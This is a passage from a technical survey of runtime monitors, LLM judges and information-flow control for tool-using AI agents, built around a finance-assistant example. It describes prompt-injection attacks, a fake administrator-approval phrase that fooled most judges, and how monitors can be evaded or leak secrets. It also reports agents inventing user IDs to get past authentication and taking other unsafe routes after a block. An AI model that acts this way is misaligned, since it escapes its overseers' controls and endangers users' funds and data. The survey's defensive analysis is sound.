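More generally, edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, given mild conditions on computability. A property is a renewal property if an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. The monitor empties its buffer at each of those points. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some non-safety properties.

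The technique fails for "every opened resource is eventually closed" if there are several resources. A program can keep opening a new resource before closing the previous one, so it eventually closes each resource but always has at least one open. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it can safely empty the buffer. The payment example has the same problem if each confirmation refers to a particular invoice and new payments keep arriving before old ones are confirmed.

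A monitor can also hold back an action only if the action can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, let the program receive a reply, examine what the program does with the reply, and then suppress the email.

### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

Schneider noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable too. "No user waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the halt. If the limit is ten execution steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

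*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into a general theory. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and observable ones, which it can only record. Clock ticks are observable, and for many monitors, administrative changes such as giving a user a new role are too.

One of their example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by recording the failure, counting the ticks and refusing logins until the three units have passed. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. No monitor can enforce this one, because the violation occurs at a clock tick and the monitor cannot make a delivery happen.

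Basin and colleagues proved that a policy is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold. Every violating run must have a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action, a program must be able to determine whether a finite run can still be part of an acceptable one, and the empty run must be acceptable. For the finance assistant, "make no payment to a supplier after a manager removes it from the list" meets these conditions even if the monitor cannot prevent the removal, but "pay every approved invoice within 30 days" does not.

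If a finite automaton describes a policy, an algorithm can decide whether the policy is enforceable. The algorithm's memory use grows at most polynomially with the size of the automaton, but its running time may grow exponentially. Basin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide enforceability for every policy described by a finite automaton with an unlimited stack.

### Irreversible tool calls

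*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that use tools. Ray's monitor, called a gate, refuses a single tool call and lets the run continue. It must decide before the call takes effect, and it may use the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a supplier is on the approved list. The main theorem assumes that these answers are always correct.

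The theorem covers any policy that permits at least one run. A gate can enforce the policy, both soundly and transparently, if and only if two things are true:

- The policy is a safety property.
- An automaton of the gate's type, with storage for data and counters, can recognise which finite traces have not yet broken it.

If both are true, the gate is straightforward to build. It runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would lead to a bad state.

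The policy must be a safety property. If it were not, some endless run would break the policy even though every finite prefix of that run had an acceptable continuation. At each step, the gate would have the same information as in some acceptable run. Transparency requires the gate to allow the step in the acceptable run, so it would also allow the step in the violating run. The gate would therefore let the whole violating run through, even if it made random choices, and so would not be sound.

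This is why Ray's gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". The gate has to allow a payment because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the money has already gone and the gate cannot reverse the payment. An edit automaton could have kept the payment in its buffer, but Ray's gate has to answer each call as it comes.

Designers can often avoid this limit by changing the rule or the tool. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and it has the precedence form that VIGIL offers. The company could also split the payment tool into one step that prepares a transfer and another that releases it, which restores the ability to wait. The agent must then continue without knowing whether the transfer will go through, which is a problem if its next step depends on the bank's response. The gate still cannot enforce duties that arise only after an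 irreversible act, such as sending a receipt for each payment. The same limit applies to VIGIL, which Li and colleagues built on Schneider's result.

A gate may also replace a forbidden call with a permitted one. Ray proves that this does not increase the number of policies a gate can enforce, but it can make the agent more useful. *LEANGUARD* (2026) searches for an edit to the agent's call that preserves the user's intent, then proves that the policy permits the edited call.

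### The payment rule on a trace

For the payment rule, the gate needs a counter for each combination of supplier and day. Suppose the planning model asks to pay one approved supplier €3,000, €1,500 and €1,000 on the same day:

| Requested payment | Counter before | Counter if paid | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | €0 | €3,000 | allow | €3,000 |
| €1,500 | €3,000 | €4,500 | allow | €4,500 |
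| €1,000 | €4,500 | €5,500 | block | €4,500 |

The gate blocks the €1,000 payment only because the counter stands at €4,500. The blocked payment does not change the counter, so the gate would still allow a payment of €500. The gate could also replace the €1,000 payment with one of €500, but that would leave the invoice half paid, which probably nobody wants.

Each new day has its own counters, which start at zero, so they never need resetting. The date has to come from a trusted clock. If the planning model could supply it, an injected instruction could make the model get round the limit by giving every payment a different date.

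### Analysing policies that count

Enforcing a counting policy takes only a comparison and an addition for each payment, but analysing it beforehand can be much harder. For example, a policy that never refuses anything is probably a mistake. Ray shows that no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it ever refuses anything, if the language allows two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

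The proof uses the fact that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. Ray constructs a policy that follows such a machine step by step and refuses an action only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could determine whether such a policy ever refuses an action could therefore determine whether any given computation halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A gate can still enforce the policy because it only has to compute one step at a time.

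Ray also describes a restricted language for which the analysis is always possible, again with polynomial memory. Its counters can only go up, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. Each supplier's counters must be independent of every other supplier's. Two simplifications then make the problem finite. The analysis can treat all totals above €5,000 as one value, because they have the same consequences. It also needs to check only one supplier to find out whether a violation is possible, because the rule is the same for every supplier.

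Spending caps, quotas, rate limits and "send nothing after the user revokes access" can all be expressed in this language. A cap that subtracts refunds from the day's total cannot, because its counter can go down. Ray's guarantee does not cover such a cap, although analysis is still possible with one counter of this kind.

### Rules that depend on meaning

Suppose the company forbids sending mail that contains personal data to addresses outside an approved list. The gate can look up the address, but it needs a judge, usually a language model, to assess whether the text contains personal data. The judge gives each mail a risk score, and the gate blocks the mail if the score reaches a threshold.

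The judge can miss a violation or cause a false block, which stops legitimate mail. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray applies a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to this trade-off. For any given information and tolerated miss rate, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of judges can beat. Additional information, such as who asked for the mail, can lower this minimum, although a particular model and prompt may make poor use of it.

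A low miss rate per action can still mean a high risk over many actions. Suppose a judge misses 2% of violations and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The probability that the judge catches all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 64%. Keeping that probability to 5% would require a judge that misses only about one violation in 1,000.

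Real attempts are rarely independent. If the judge overlooks a certain wording every time, an attacker only has to find that wording once. But if all 50 attempts use the same wording, the later ones may add no risk. Without independence, a miss rate of 2% per attempt implies only that the probability of at least one miss in 50 attempts is between 2% and 100%, whereas the payment counter blocks the fiftieth attempt as reliably as the first.

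### What calibration certifies

Instead of guessing a threshold, designers can set it by conformal calibration, which uses examples of known violations. To limit the miss rate for a single action to 5%, they might proceed as follows:

1. They collect 99 violations and have the judge score them.
2. They take the fifth-lowest score as the threshold.
3. The gate blocks every action that scores at or above it.

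If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places are below the threshold, so the gate has a 5% probability of missing the violation. This assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new violation with any of the examples would not change the probabilities.

The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but then the threshold may be so low that the gate blocks almost everything. The guarantee covers only misses, and it is an average over possible sets of examples, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5%.

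Calibration needs many examples of violations. With fewer than 19, a check can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% only by blocking every action. To guarantee 5% for a whole run of 50 actions, Ray's basic method divides the 5% by 50, which requires at least 999 examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, but the sample runs must be representative of real ones.

The guarantee does not hold against an attacker, who can choose violations unlike the examples. Ray proves that the upper limit on risk then rises by the number of actions multiplied by the largest increase in miss rate the attacker can cause. In a run of 50 actions, an increase of two percentage points raises the limit to 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

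Ray measured how easily an attacker could cause such an increase by adding a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's approval to each of 35 violations. With a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, the rate rose from 23% to 80%. Results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed fewer violations with the phrase than without it. The test used only one phrase, so it doesn't show how those models would do against an attacker who tried many.

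### A comparison of 23 judges

Ray also gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of injected attacks. Ray measured the probability that each judge would score a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen user task, which would be 50% for guessing. The judges ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better. No judge was significantly better than Gemma 2 9B, which scored 81%, after correction for the number of comparisons. But the sample was too small to show that the judges were equally good, since the test could easily have missed differences of around ten percentage points.

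With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because each calibration used only half of the 35 attacks, fewer than the 19 needed for that target. With a target of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks.

These figures probably understate how well judges would perform in a well-designed system. The judges saw the instructions but not their source, and an injected instruction to send a payment can read just like a user's request. In another test, Ray presented 123 tool calls in two versions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7-billion-weight model gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 cases, while a 3-billion-weight model gave both versions the same score in 108. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, where violations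 were easier to recognise, the 7-billion-weight model did well even after calibration to a 10% target, missing about 6% of violations and blocking 3% of legitimate calls.

A product sold as a guardrail is not necessarily a better judge. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among the hand-picked calls but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks. It had about 10% false blocks in each case.

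### How blocking changes later behaviour

All these tests score a fixed list of actions, but in a real run an agent responds to a refusal. Ray describes two imaginary systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No test that only records ungated runs and scores them afterwards can distinguish them, although the second system needs more blocking to remain safe.

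To measure the effect, Ray ran an agent based on a 7-billion-weight model through 949 AgentDojo episodes with each of two gates and with none:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-weight judge, higher threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-weight judge, lower threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. It also reduced the share of office tasks completed from 26% to 16%, although no attack in that group succeeded even without a gate. With the lighter gate, attacks fell from 45 to 30, but the drop was not statistically significant.

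In a second set of 389 paired episodes, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place. With no gate, 45 attacks succeeded against the same agent in the first run of those episodes and 38 in the second, so some outcomes change by chance. The five attacks are therefore evidence, but not proof as Ray claims, that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack.

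Other work suggests that agents look for ways around a refusal. Dantas and colleagues report that in tests on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, models invented user IDs to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when the direct one was blocked. They conclude that preventing unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely.

A gate can allow for this by taking its own earlier decisions into account. Ray calculated the benefit in a small artificial model in which an agent whose proposal is blocked makes one more. The second proposal gets the same score in every run, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score and 2% of the time if the first had a low one. With the risk of an unsafe run limited to 5%, the best gate that stored the first score blocked an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per run, compared with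 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and the step number.

Blocking can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short Python checks on the arguments of tool calls and the state of a database. The checks raised the task completion rate in some cases, because they stopped the agent from silently corrupting records in ways it could not undo.

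## Can a component be stopped from passing on what it has read?

The gateway that enforces the payment rule needs only the payee, the amount and the day's total. A monitor that enforces the mail rule needs the source of a message's contents, which the text may not show. If the planning model reads a salary of €84,000 and writes "seven thousand a month", a search for the original figure finds nothing. Information-flow control therefore labels data when it enters the system and passes the label on to anything a program derives from it. The monitor can then check the label instead of the wording.

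### Levels of secrecy and trust

The simplest labels have two levels of secrecy (public and secret) and two of trust (trusted and untrusted). Secret information may not become part of something public, though the reverse is allowed. Likewise, untrusted data may not become part of something labeled trusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, a report based on nine public files and one secret file is secret.

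Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, pair the two scales, which gives four labels. For the finance assistant they might look like this:

| Data | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company's opening hours | public | trusted |
| A stranger's invoice | public | untrusted |
| A payroll record | secret | trusted |
| A draft that uses the invoice and the payroll record | secret | untrusted |

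The mail rule keeps only the last of these from outsiders.

Labels can also list the people who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. To track trust, a label can list everyone who could have written the data. The summary's label then lists everyone who could have written either report.

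### The Bell–LaPadula rules

An older approach, developed by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula in the 1970s for military computers, compares the classification level of data with the clearance of the person or program handling it. A program may not read anything above its clearance ("no read up") or write to anyone with a lower clearance ("no write down"). The second rule protects against a program that has a legitimate reason to read secrets but then copies them somewhere public.

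*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) expresses both rules as a policy for an agent with a file tool and a mail tool. The agent may open a file if the agent's clearance is at least the file's level, and may send mail if the recipient's clearance is at least the agent's.

These rules are easy to enforce but coarse. If the planning model has clearance for payroll data, it may never write to a supplier, even about a delivery date and even before it has opened any payroll records. The company would need separate assistants for payroll and suppliers. Labels on data are more flexible, because the restriction starts only when the assistant reads something secret.

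### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of keeping a secret in 1982. Their property, noninterference, compares two runs of the same system. In a simple form, for all inputs x and x′:

```
if  x =L x′  then  run(x) =L run(x′)
```

Here `=L` means that the two sides have the same public parts, though their secret parts may differ. Suppose the finance assistant runs twice with the same request and documents, except that the finance director's salary is €84,000 in one run and €120,000 in the other. If an outsider receives identical mail in both runs, they can't tell from it which salary is real. Noninterference requires the mail to be identical for every possible pair of payrolls.

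The mail rule is slightly weaker. Each mail to an outsider must either stay the same when the payroll changes or stay the same when the untrusted documents change. The assistant may therefore send a former employee a payslip at the user's request, and may answer a stranger's question from public facts.

A monitor cannot compare runs, but it can use labels to apply a stricter test. A text is labelled "secret" if secret data could have influenced it. A monitor that relies on these labels will refuse to send "Thank you for your letter" if the model wrote it after reading the payroll, even though the sentence would have been the same with any other payroll.

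### Implicit flows

A program can reveal a secret without copying it, which is called an implicit flow. If a program emails an outsider the word "Hello" only when a salary exceeds €100,000, the email contains nothing confidential, but its arrival reveals that the salary is above that amount. To catch this, an interpreter keeps a label for the current branch of the program. When the branch depends on a secret, the interpreter treats everything the program does there as secret and blocks the email.

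The branch that a program skips is harder to deal with. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use an example that goes back to a paper by J. S. Fenton from 1974. Adapted to payroll data, it might read:

```
1  rich = True
2  flag = True
3  if salary > 100000: flag = False
4  if flag: rich = False
5  if rich: send_mail(outsider, "Hello")
```

Suppose the interpreter changes a variable's label only when the program assigns to that variable:

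| Salary | `flag` after line 3 | `rich` after line 4 | Mail sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| €120,000 | False, secret | True, public | yes |
| €80,000 | True, public | False, public | no |

With the higher salary, the program skips the assignment in line 4, so `rich` never gets a secret label. The monitor lets the mail through in line 5, and it arrives exactly when the salary is above €100,000.

The usual remedy is to stop a program when it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The program then stops at line 3 if the salary is €120,000 and runs to the end if it is €80,000. The outsider gets no mail in either case, but anyone who can tell whether the program finished still learns one bit about the salary.

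Language models produce implicit flows too. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that a tool's name may be copied exactly from a trusted list even though untrusted text caused the model to choose it. A label that recorded only where the name came from would miss that influence.

### Deliberate release

Strict noninterference would forbid many useful things. Suppose an employee applies for a mortgage, and the bank writes to the company to ask whether she earns at least €40,000. The reply depends on payroll data and on a letter from outside, so the mail rule forbids it, although she wants the company to send it.

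Declassification deliberately lowers the secrecy label of particular data. Endorsement, its counterpart for trust, marks untrusted data as trusted. Both weaken the guarantee, so designers try to specify exactly what may pass and where it may go.

A release can be very narrow, as in Santos-Grueiro's system. A model reads an error log that anybody could have written and proposes the path of a file to repair. Ordinary trusted code puts the path into standard form, checks it against the project and issues a release that is valid only for the path field of one kind of tool call. The same text cannot be used to select the tool or mark a change as approved. Santos-Grueiro calls this step declassification, but it concerns trust, and most researchers would call it endorsement.

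The company could treat the bank's question similarly. Trusted code would compare the salary with €40,000 and release a single "yes" or "no" to the bank's address. It would also have to limit the number of questions, because someone who chooses a new threshold each time can find any salary below €1 million to the nearest euro in 20 questions.

### Why a language model is a hard case

An interpreter can track which variables enter a calculation in an ordinary program, but a language model computes each word from its whole context, and nobody can reliably determine which parts affected a given answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give every answer the join of all the labels in its context.

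The answer then becomes part of the context for the next step, so the label can only become more restrictive. Suppose the finance assistant reads a stranger's invoice and then looks up a salary for the personnel department. From then on, everything it writes is labelled secret and untrusted, and the monitor blocks all its mail to outsiders, even a note confirming a meeting. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a basic agent completed 93% of tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, but only 20% when policies on such labels were enforced.

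One way to loosen the labels is to find the messages that influenced an answer and have the model generate the answer again from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues mention this approach but do not use it. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label, though the choice of messages may depend on the ones left out. Clearing the context also loosens the labels, but the assistant loses everything it has learned. Most current designs instead keep restricted data out of the planning model's context.

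### Two models

Simon Willison proposed the two-model pattern in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software between the two models stores the text in variables and gives the planning model only the variable names.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails as a Slack message. The planning model requests the emails and receives only the name of a variable that holds them. It calls the quarantined model to summarise that variable's contents, and the software stores the summary in a second variable. The planning model then calls the Slack tool with the second variable as the message. Because the planning model has never read the emails, an instruction injected into one of them cannot make it call another tool.

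The line can still affect the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that gets the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Changing a more important value does more damage. If the user asks the finance assistant to pay Dupont's invoice to the account named in Dupont's email, an attacker who can alter the email can replace the account number without changing the plan.

### CaMeL

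Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed CaMeL to protect such values as well. The planning model translates the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before it reads anything else. For Dupont's invoice, the program might be:

```
mail    = find_mail(sender="Dupont")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account number?", mail)
pay(payee=account, amount=400)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are labels in the sense used here. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy for `pay` could deny this call because the account number came from an email.

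The program fixes which actions are possible, but a carelessly written program can remove that protection. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs the planning model wrote a loop with one branch for every tool, so the contents of the file determined which actions were taken, and an injected attack succeeded.

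They also found gaps in how the interpreter tracks labels. It misses the skipped assignment in Fenton's example, and it treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into a piece of text. Another gap is outside the interpreter, where an ordinary Python loop gets a new program from the planning model whenever one fails. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, whose exceptions and changeable types make it hard to analyse where information goes, and recommends a language designed for security.

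CaMeL's protection depends on the user's request, the planning model, the interpreter, the policies and the tools, including the tags they put on their results. It holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. The design rules out tasks in which the planning model has to read a result before it can decide what to do next. The program can choose between branches, but the planning model has to write them all in advance. For example, the assistant can't sort out whatever Dupont is complaining about, because the planning model would have to read the complaint to know what to do.

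### FIDES and PRUDENTIA

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model keep planning during the run. It labels the parts of each tool result separately and hides a part only if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. In a list of payments, for example, the planning model might see the dates and amounts, but only variable names in place of the descriptions, which outsiders wrote.

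The planning model can open a variable, but the context then takes on its label. To reduce the cost of doing so, FIDES can restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers. Costa and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether there is a proposal, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
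3. The planning model opens the answer. Its context now contains one bit of untrusted information.
4. If the answer is "yes", the planning model asks the quarantined model for the date and participants and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

The label records the answer's form as well as its secrecy and trust. A policy can therefore allow further actions after a yes-or-no answer but forbid them after free text, which can contain an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

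FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the secrets must not change what those calls write to public places, but the secrets may still affect which calls the agent makes. For example, if the assistant writes to supplier A before supplier B only when a certain salary is high, the order reveals something about the salary, and explicit secrecy permits this. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

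Like CaMeL, FIDES relies on the user, the planning model and the tools. It also depends on accurate labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company doesn't have a list of those fields in advance. With those labels, FIDES rules out tasks in which an outside document tells the agent what to do, such as paying a bill by following the instructions in a file.

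*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes the same group's next system, PRUDENTIA, which is designed to recover some of these tasks. It keeps the enforcement of FIDES but tells the planning model about the labels and policies. Before the model opens a variable, its instructions require it to explain why it must and to list the calls it will make afterwards. The monitor still blocks forbidden calls if the model ignores these instructions, so the instructions affect only how much work gets done.

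PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring an important action. Reading the list makes the agent's context untrusted, so the user would normally have to approve ten separate calls. If she endorses the email instead, she confirms once that it is genuine and the agent does the rest alone. Her judgement then becomes part of the trusted base, so if she overlooks an eleventh item that an attacker added, the agent may carry that out too.

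Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether a secret may be released usually depends on the situation, and they think approving each call reflects this better. Their policy for tools that send data out is close to the mail rule. It allows a call if a trusted context produced it, or if every recipient may read the data. To enforce the mail rule exactly, the company would also have to require the text of the mail to be trusted. Otherwise a planning model with a clean context could insert a hidden variable containing a stranger's words next to a salary.

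### The mail rule on an event graph

FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, leaves the agent as it is and uses instrumentation to record every message, tool call and tool result, with links to the events that could have influenced it. A message from a language model depends on all the messages in the model's context.

The policy consists of rules in Datalog, a query language from database research. With shortened variable names, the rules for the mail example are:

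```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second rule is recursive, so an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event, directly or through any number of other events.

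Suppose the finance assistant has a separate model that drafts its mail. A supplier's mail contains an injected line asking for the finance director's salary, and the planning model falls for it:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on | Tainted | HasSecret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | The user asks for a reply to the supplier's mail | | no | no |
| e2 | The document reader returns the mail | e1 | yes | no |
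| e3 | The planning model requests the director's payroll record | e1, e2 | yes | no |
| e4 | The payroll tool returns the record | e3 | yes | yes |
| e5 | The planning model sends notes to the drafting model | e1, e2, e3, e4 | yes | yes |
| e6 | The drafting model requests a mail to the supplier | e5 | yes | yes |

The rules are given only two facts about the sources, that e2 is untrusted input and that e4 is sensitive input. The recursive rules carry the untrusted mark from e2 through e3 and e5 to e6, and the sensitive mark from e4 through e5 to e6. Before the mail tool runs, FORGE's monitor holds the request until the graph contains everything that e6 depends on. It then adds the fact that the recipient is external, derives `Deny(e6)`, blocks the mail and returns the reason to the agent.

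The drafting model never read the supplier's mail or the payroll record directly, so a rule that checked only one step back would have let the mail through. A graph can also be more precise than a log. If another sub-agent reads payroll data at the same moment in a separate conversation, the graph doesn't link that event to e6, but a rule about everything that happened earlier in the run would still count it.

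Datalog suits this job because its evaluation always ends, gives exactly one result, and takes time that grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. Policies can also call outside functions, including classifiers, and are then only as reliable as those functions.

Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, FORGE does not rely on the planning model. Its trusted base consists of the instrumentation, the graph, the monitor and the policy. Palumbo and colleagues state that the guarantee requires complete mediation and accurate records of events and their dependencies. FORGE can let a forbidden email through if the graph is missing a link, and can refuse an action unnecessarily if the graph has a link it doesn't need. It checks only actions that an agent attempts, so it cannot prevent an outsider from learning something from the absence of an email.

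With these rules, FORGE blocks the reply to the mortgage bank. It also blocks a harmless "Thank you" if e2 and e4 are in the context. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a second policy that checks where each argument came from and whether the user asked for the action, instead of checking everything in the context. On AgentDojo, agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under this policy as under one modelled on FIDES, though still fewer than without enforcement.

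### The LLMbda calculus

The gaps in CaMeL's interpreter are small programming errors that testing could easily miss. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it. The language extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with commands to send a prompt, receive a reply, and copy or clear a conversation. It also covers agents that run code a model has just written.

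Every value and every conversation has a label. When the program sends a prompt, the conversation adds the prompt's label to its own, and any reply runs under the conversation's label. A programmer can build the two-model pattern from these parts. The program copies the conversation, clears the copy, uses it to ask a question about an untrusted document and then discards it. The answer carries the label "untrusted", but the main conversation keeps its original label.

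The theorem has to be probabilistic because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Two identical runs may produce different emails, so comparing single outputs would prove nothing. Garby and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of everything an observer might see.

It also has to allow for runs that never finish, including those that the interpreter stops because of a violation. As in Fenton's example, whether a run stops may depend on a secret. A theorem that tolerates this is termination-insensitive. Take an outsider who could see two possible mails, under two different payrolls:

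| What the outsider observes | Payroll A | Payroll B |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 60% | 50% |
| "Noted" | 30% | 40% |
| No result, because the run does not finish | 10% | 10% |

The theorem requires the two columns to be compatible, meaning that some third set of probabilities for the two mails is at least as large as both columns in each row and adds up to no more than 100%. Here, 60% for "Thanks" and 40% for "Noted" meet these conditions, so the difference between the columns could come entirely from which runs got stuck. If every run finished, and the probabilities of "Thanks" and "Noted" were 60% and 40% under payroll A but 50% each under payroll B, the third set would need at least 60% and 50%, which add up to 110%. For programs that always finish, the theorem therefore requires exactly the same probabilities under both payrolls.

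In symbols, let μ and ν be the probabilities that an observer at level m sees after two starting points that look the same at that level. The theorem states that for every program and every m:

```
there is an ω with total at most 1 such that  μ ≤ ω  and  ν ≤ ω
```

The statistical distance between μ and ν, which is half the sum of the differences, is therefore at most the average probability that a run does not finish. In the table, both are 10%. The theorem covers one run, so a script that restarted failed runs from outside could reintroduce the leak found in CaMeL's retry loop. In Garby and colleagues' agent, the retries are part of the program. The agent first tests its plan in an artificial copy of the environment, where all data count as trusted, and uses the real tools only when the plan works.

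Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem. The interpreter that calls the language model is also written in Lean, and the proofs are about that interpreter. They do not depend on the model resisting prompt injection.

The calculus treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, so the theorem does not cover a real mail server or database. The people who write the tool library have to label its sources correctly and add the right check before every sensitive action.

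Programs may also endorse untrusted data, and the theorem then does not protect trust. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets. But the mail rule still depends on trust, because it allows secret data in a mail as long as no untrusted document influenced it. A plan that endorsed a stranger's letter could mail out a salary under that letter's influence and still pass the check.

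Garby and colleagues' agent needs endorsement to carry out tasks such as following a file's instructions to pay a bill. With endorsement enabled, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times by replacing the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they claim to stop. Genuine and forged invoices both come from outside and have the same label, so a policy based on labels must accept or refuse both. The finance assistant exists to pay invoices from outside, so the company has to let their contents through and rely on the list of approved suppliers and the manager's approval to catch a forgery.

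## Can a model be kept from knowing something at all?

Labels restrict what a component does with data it reads during a run, but the merger rule concerns what a model has already learned in training. In training, a program compares the model's prediction of each next word in a text with the actual word, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. Each batch of text can change nearly all the weights, and the model uses those weights for everything it writes. Any training example can therefore affect any output, and no identifiable part of the model corresponds to a particular file.

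*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes a dilemma for a company that wants to train a code-completion model on its own repositories. A model trained on all of them may suggest code from projects that an employee has no permission to see, but training only on the repositories open to everyone makes the suggestions worse.

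*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) tested access control that relied only on instructions in the prompt and found it ineffective. Researchers have therefore turned to the training process and the structure of the model.

### Noninterference for training data

Tiwari and colleagues divide the training data D into domains, such as one for each project or department. A user's access policy, a, lists the domains that the user may see. Two versions of the training data, D and D′, count as equal for this user if they are identical in every domain on the list, however much they differ elsewhere. A model M then satisfies noninterference if, for all such pairs and every request x:

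```
if  D =a D′  then  M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)
```

Each side of the second equation is the complete probability distribution over possible outputs, including where each output ends. If D′ has an empty merger folder, the formula means that an employee without clearance gets the same distribution of answers whether or not the merger files were in the training data. D′ could also contain files about a merger with a different company, so the answers can't reveal which company it is either. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the texts, and the comparison must hold these fixed.

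A company can meet this definition with existing techniques. It can train only on public data, but the model will be worse. Tiwari and colleagues measured this using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2, a small language model, had an average perplexity of 55.5 on posts from 50 Reddit forums before fine-tuning (further training) on those forums and 29.8 after fine-tuning on all of them.

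The company can also train a separate model for each access policy. The merger rule alone needs only two models, one trained with the merger files and one without, but fifty domains allow more than a quadrillion policies. The company can instead keep the files out of training and let the model look them up during the run, when ordinary access checks and labels apply. Tiwari and colleagues expect lookup and training to complement each other, because training is better for learning a writing style or combining a large amount of material.

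### Expert modules

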